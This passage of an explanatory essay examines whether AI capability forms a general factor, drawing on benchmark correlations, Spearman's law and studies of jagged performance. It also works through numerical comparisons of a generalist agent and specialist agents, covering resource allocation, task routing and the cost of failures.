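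Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor, which accounts for 72% of the common variance, is largely a stand-in for size. His own model includes size and splits this factor into two, which account for 41% and 36%. But the model also transforms the scores to allow for each test's floor and ceiling. When he kept the transformation but left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The split therefore seems to come mostly from the transformation rather than from controlling for size.

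None of these studies has measured how much shared training data explains the correlations. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism, and that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A company that wants to rank well on a leaderboard will work on all of its benchmarks at once, and a company with more money can do more of this, so the correlations would partly reflect budgets. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train many models of the same size on deliberately different data and see how much of the manifold remained, which would be expensive.

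### Does the factor weaken as models improve?

A direct test of Spearman's law would group language models by ability and compare the correlations between tasks within each group. Krakauer's comparison of models from different periods comes closest, because later models are generally more able. He used four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

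| Models released | Number of models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

From 2023 onwards this looks just like Spearman's law. Krakauer attributes the decline to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to models' growing use of tools. The results are provisional, as he says, because each period includes only three to eight models.

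Jensen's objection fits these figures well. By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so the models in the last group had little room to differ. By the same calculation as for Spearman's groups, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.43 if the standard deviation of general ability shrank to a bit under a third of its earlier value and nothing else changed. Krakauer notes that a benchmark near its ceiling is useless for factor analysis. When he instead added the models one by one to a single growing population, which kept the old weak models in, the first component always accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the same four benchmarks.

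The evidence from language models doesn't settle whether the general factor is weaker, stronger, or equally strong in more capable populations. To find out, researchers would need many models of similar age, harder tests for the more capable ones, and about the same spread of ability in each group.

The strong factor is still useful for prediction, although less so for any particular model. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, leaving out one benchmark at a time. A model's average on the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the missing score. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81% with the best-fitting methods but lowered it with others.

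Even 77% leaves a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one prediction in twenty will be wrong by more than 0.9 standard deviations, so a model predicted to be average could be better or worse than four-fifths of the field. A buyer who cares about one kind of work should therefore test the model on that work, however strongly the benchmarks correlate.

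## Second-best at everything, or best at a few things

A buyer who has tested every agent on every task still has to choose between them. Suppose there are six agents and five tasks. Five of the agents are specialists, each scoring 1 on a different task and 0.2 on the other four. The sixth scores 0.8 on every task, so it comes second on all five.

| Agent | Tasks won | Mean | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
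| Each specialist | 1 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| Second-best agent | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The second-best agent ranks last by number of wins but first, by a wide margin, on mean score and worst-task score. It also beats each specialist head to head on four of the five tasks. Similarly, in an election, a candidate who is everyone's second choice can get no first-choice votes but would beat any single rival in a two-way race.

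Counting wins ignores the margin of victory. If every specialist's score on its own task fell from 1 to 0.81, each would still have one win, but if it fell to 0.79, the second-best agent would win all five tasks. Wins are the right measure when only the winner gets paid, as in a race for a patent. The mean is the right measure for an agent that earns money for every successful job, and the score on the worst task is the right measure for an expedition that can take only one agent.

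The mean also depends on how much each task counts. If a specialist's own task makes up a share $w$ of the work, the specialist averages $0.2 + 0.8w$. The second-best agent, which averages 0.8, therefore beats every specialist unless a single task makes up at least three-quarters of the work.

### Why effort on easy tasks pays

The example favors the second-best agent, whose scores add up to 4, while a specialist's add up to 1.8. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same amount of effort, and the result would then depend on whether the last gains in a score take more effort than the first.

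Suppose reaching a score of $s$ on a task takes $s^2$ units of effort. A specialist that scores 1 on one task and 0.2 on four others uses $1 + 4 \times 0.04 = 1.16$ units. An agent that spreads the same effort evenly scores $\sqrt{1.16/5} = 0.48$ on every task, which beats the specialist's mean of 0.36. But if a score of $s$ takes $\sqrt{s}$ units, half the effort needed for a perfect score achieves a score of only 0.25, and an agent that spreads the specialist's effort evenly scores only 0.31. Surgery may be like this, since someone with half a surgeon's training may be much less than half as useful to patients.

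The 2021 paper that introduced spread and normalised generality makes the resource argument in terms of difficulty. It assumes that an agent's resources are limited, that harder tasks use more of them, and that all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarded. The agent then succeeds most often by covering the easy tasks before any hard ones, which is also what the paper means by generality. For example, a species that copes with two easy situations should do better than one that copes only with a third, harder one.

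Suppose there are five subjects, each with ten tasks of difficulty 1 to 10, and a task of difficulty n takes n hours to learn. An agent with 55 hours can master one subject and pass 10 tasks, or it can learn every task up to difficulty 4 in all five subjects, plus one task of difficulty 5, and pass 21.

Unequal rewards can reverse this. If tasks in one subject are worth more than 3.2 times as much as the others, or come up that much more often, mastering that subject earns more than spreading effort evenly. A mixture of the two may earn even more. The 2021 paper acknowledges that real tasks are neither equally likely nor equally rewarded, and that this pushes agents to specialise. Its argument works best for an agent that knows little about which tasks it will face.

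The calculation also assumes that tasks share no preparation time. If every subject takes 30 hours of preparation before the first task, an agent with 85 hours can master one subject and pass 10 tasks, or start two and pass 9 in total. It doesn't have enough time to start three.

### Sending each task to the right specialist

A user can send different tasks to different agents. If each task goes to the right specialist, the five together score 1 on everything, and adding the second-best agent wouldn't improve their score. If each task goes to the right specialist only with probability $r$, the team averages $0.2 + 0.8r$, so it beats the second-best agent only if more than three in four tasks go to the right specialist. Sending tasks to specialists at random gives an average of 0.36.

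The second-best agent is also a good fallback. If a dispatcher recognises half the tasks with certainty and gives the rest to the second-best agent, the average is 0.9.

A "big switch" agent contains the specialists and chooses which one to use for each task. If it always recognises the task, it gets the same scores as the perfect agent, so any measure based on scores must rate the two as equally general. This seems right for the tasks in the battery. Hernández-Orallo sees no strict line between modularity and generality in such systems, because an agent that is good at many tasks may also need to explore a problem before deciding how to tackle it. A switch can also choose between groups of related problems instead of single tasks.

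A switch with a separate solution for each task fails when the range of tasks is too wide. If tasks vary in ten independent ways, with four possibilities for each, there are $4^{10}$, or just over a million, kinds of task. The designer would have to write a solution for each kind and a way to recognise it, and would still have no solution for a task that varied in an eleventh way. Hernández-Orallo makes an exception for tasks of memory or retrieval, where a huge table of ready-made answers may be what is needed. For other tasks, each specialist has to cover a group of problems, including some that its designer never saw, so it has to be somewhat general itself. An evaluator can check whether an agent relies on a fixed list of solutions by testing it on tasks that combine familiar features in new ways.

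### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want AI developers to embrace specialisation. They argue that an agent that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", where tasks compete for the same parts of a model and reduce its performance. Planning in arbitrary environments can require impossible amounts of computation, but an agent may avoid this by handling only a restricted set of situations.

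Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It improved greatly on earlier methods by concentrating on that one problem, and they doubt a system that also had to fold laundry would match it.

The point about infinitely many tasks is weak, because no agent has to be equally good at all of them. Negative transfer is a more serious problem, though Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks share a structure. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialist in the laundry example if it developed specialised parts of its own. Some AI models already send queries to different subsets of their parameters. But such a model is a kind of big switch, and its results can be as general as anyone could want. The argument is therefore about how to build broad systems and doesn't settle whether to build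 them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer. They think people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

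That answer is correct, but we would expect a second-best agent to lose to a chess program. Losing shows that people are not the best at chess, and they could still be fairly good at a very wide range of things.

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is itself very broad. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. If each row of the response matrix were a learning method, and each score its speed at learning one task, their ideal system would score high everywhere. They object to calling this general because it covers only useful tasks, but it would count as general by the usual standards of a test battery.

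### Is a broad agent worth its cost?

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a blog post from around August 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that "general intelligence" might be too simple a concept because it collapses many abilities into one. Computers had beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. This evidence is dated now that a single language model can attempt every test on a leaderboard. But he also asked whether a generalist might perform so much worse than a specialist that it was a poor way to get anything done, and that question remains open.

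He imagined agents with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. An agent's power is the product of its scores, so a low score in one ability limits the benefit of high scores in the others. He then supposed that agents with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all took the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised agent is the most powerful even though the formula penalises weak abilities.

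The obvious response is to combine specialists, which is how Armstrong himself usually pictured building a good generalist. In his example, however, they combine badly. Joining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either agent alone. If they combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The example therefore depends heavily on how well specialists combine, and its numbers are only illustrative.

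In some jobs, it is hard to combine the work of separate experts. One commenter on the post gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. Experts could advise on getting royal funding, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, but someone would still have to decide how much time to spend on each.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why evolution hadn't already filled every niche with purpose-built specialists if they were generally better than a general mind that learns a speciality. People became chemical engineers and programmers before any specialised species did. Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised and that human power took a long time to build up, with each generation adding to the last. Wei Dai's argument seems strongest for new kinds of work, for which nobody has had time to build a specialist, and weaker for an established task like chess,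 where a programmer can aim directly at the goal.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, ask the same question about how developers train AI. Performance is "jagged" when it is very good in some places and poor in others. In their theory, training divides a fixed amount of effort among skills, so giving more to one skill leaves less for the rest, unless improving one also improves another.

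They ran no experiments, and their theorem that uneven effort leads to uneven gains doesn't follow from their assumptions. Those assumptions allow a unit of effort to achieve more at some stages of training than at others. Suppose a model gets two units of effort on one skill, each adding one point, and one unit on another skill, adding two points. Both skills gain two points despite the uneven effort. Still, the theory identifies something worth measuring: how much training on one task helps or harms performance on another.

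### Strange failures and jagged performance

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against judging an AI's breadth from one surprising result, good or bad. Programs that label images can make mistakes no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. These mistakes don't prove that the programs understand nothing, as some critics conclude. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that an AI can do much else, because any evidence linking such tests to wider abilities comes from studying humans.

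The paper also argues that any ranking of all minds by intelligence requires arbitrary choices, because there are so many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to list and weight them.

Both points are sound up to a limit. A result on one task is still some evidence, though weak, about other tasks. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79, the average Zhu found among language models, scores on one account for about 62% of the variation in scores on the other. An AI with a very different design might not follow that pattern, so the warning applies most strongly to such systems. Some comparisons also don't need exact weights. For example, the second-best agent has a higher average than each specialist unless a single task carries more than three-quarters of the total weight.

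For a user, it matters more whether anyone can predict the failures. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks with known answers, and between them the AI has to guess, with larger errors on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Their average length is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge lies on the long ones, so the span under a randomly placed task is on average $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres long.

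An agent's average success rate can meet a user's needs even when its success rate on some tasks is too low. A user who can't tell which tasks those are should not rely on the agent. A user who can tell may use it for the tasks it does well and do the rest another way. If the agent had the same average but succeeded equally often on every task, both users could rely on it throughout. Evenness is therefore worth most to people who can't tell where an agent will fail.

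In the full model, the pylons stand at random points and the value of using the AI for a task is

$$U = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{q}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error on that task and $q$ is the largest such error that the user can accept. Someone who can't see $\sigma^2$ for each task should use the AI only if its average is at most $q$. When the average equals $q$, this user gains nothing overall. But by Gans's formula, a user who can see $\sigma^2$ and declines the bad tasks gains about 0.34 per task, a third of the value of perfect answers.

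Gans concludes that larger models will make smaller errors but remain just as jagged relative to their average. This is because the pylons are placed at random, so adding more shrinks all the gaps in proportion. Developers who look for failures and train on them could fill the longest gaps first, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement. Gans's model is also very simple, since it puts all tasks on a single line, but the problem it describes is real. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

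### When each kind of agent is the better choice

Which agent to choose can depend on how bad a failure is. In the table, each score is a success rate, and the figures are average values per task. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth $-L$, and a task the agent declines is worth 0.

| Arrangement | $L=0$ | $L=1$ | $L=3$ | $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best agent does everything | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | -0.20 |
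| One specialist does everything | 0.36 | -0.28 | -1.56 | -2.84 |
| One specialist does only its own task | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five specialists with perfect routing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If users can route tasks reliably, specialists are the better choice however large the loss from a failure. Protein folding suits a specialist partly because users can easily recognize a protein-folding task. If routing is imperfect, it has to be right more than three times in four for specialists to be the better choice. Changing $L$ doesn't affect that threshold, because every failure in this example causes the same loss. Building and maintaining five agents may cost more than building and maintaining one.

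Without routing, the choice depends on whether users can foresee failures. A single specialist that does everything is worse than the second-best agent in every column. But if users know its limits and give it only its own task, it matches the second-best agent at $L=3$ and is better at any higher $L$. Restricting the second-best agent to certain tasks doesn't help in the same way, because it fails one attempt in five on every task. Users could also avoid the failures of an agent that solved everything up to a known level of difficulty. Learning where a jagged agent fails can take a long time, particularly when tasks vary in many ways.

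If a user can spot a wrong answer at once and try something else, $L$ is close to 0 and breadth is very valuable, which favours the agent that is second-best at everything.

Some failures may also be worse than others. Suppose failing task 3 would be a disaster, while failing any other task would only be a nuisance. The second-best agent has a mean success rate of 0.8, but it would cause the disaster in one of every five attempts at task 3. Giving task 3 to its specialist and everything else to the second-best agent avoids this and raises the average success rate to 0.84. This takes two agents instead of five, and whoever assigns the tasks only has to recognise task 3.
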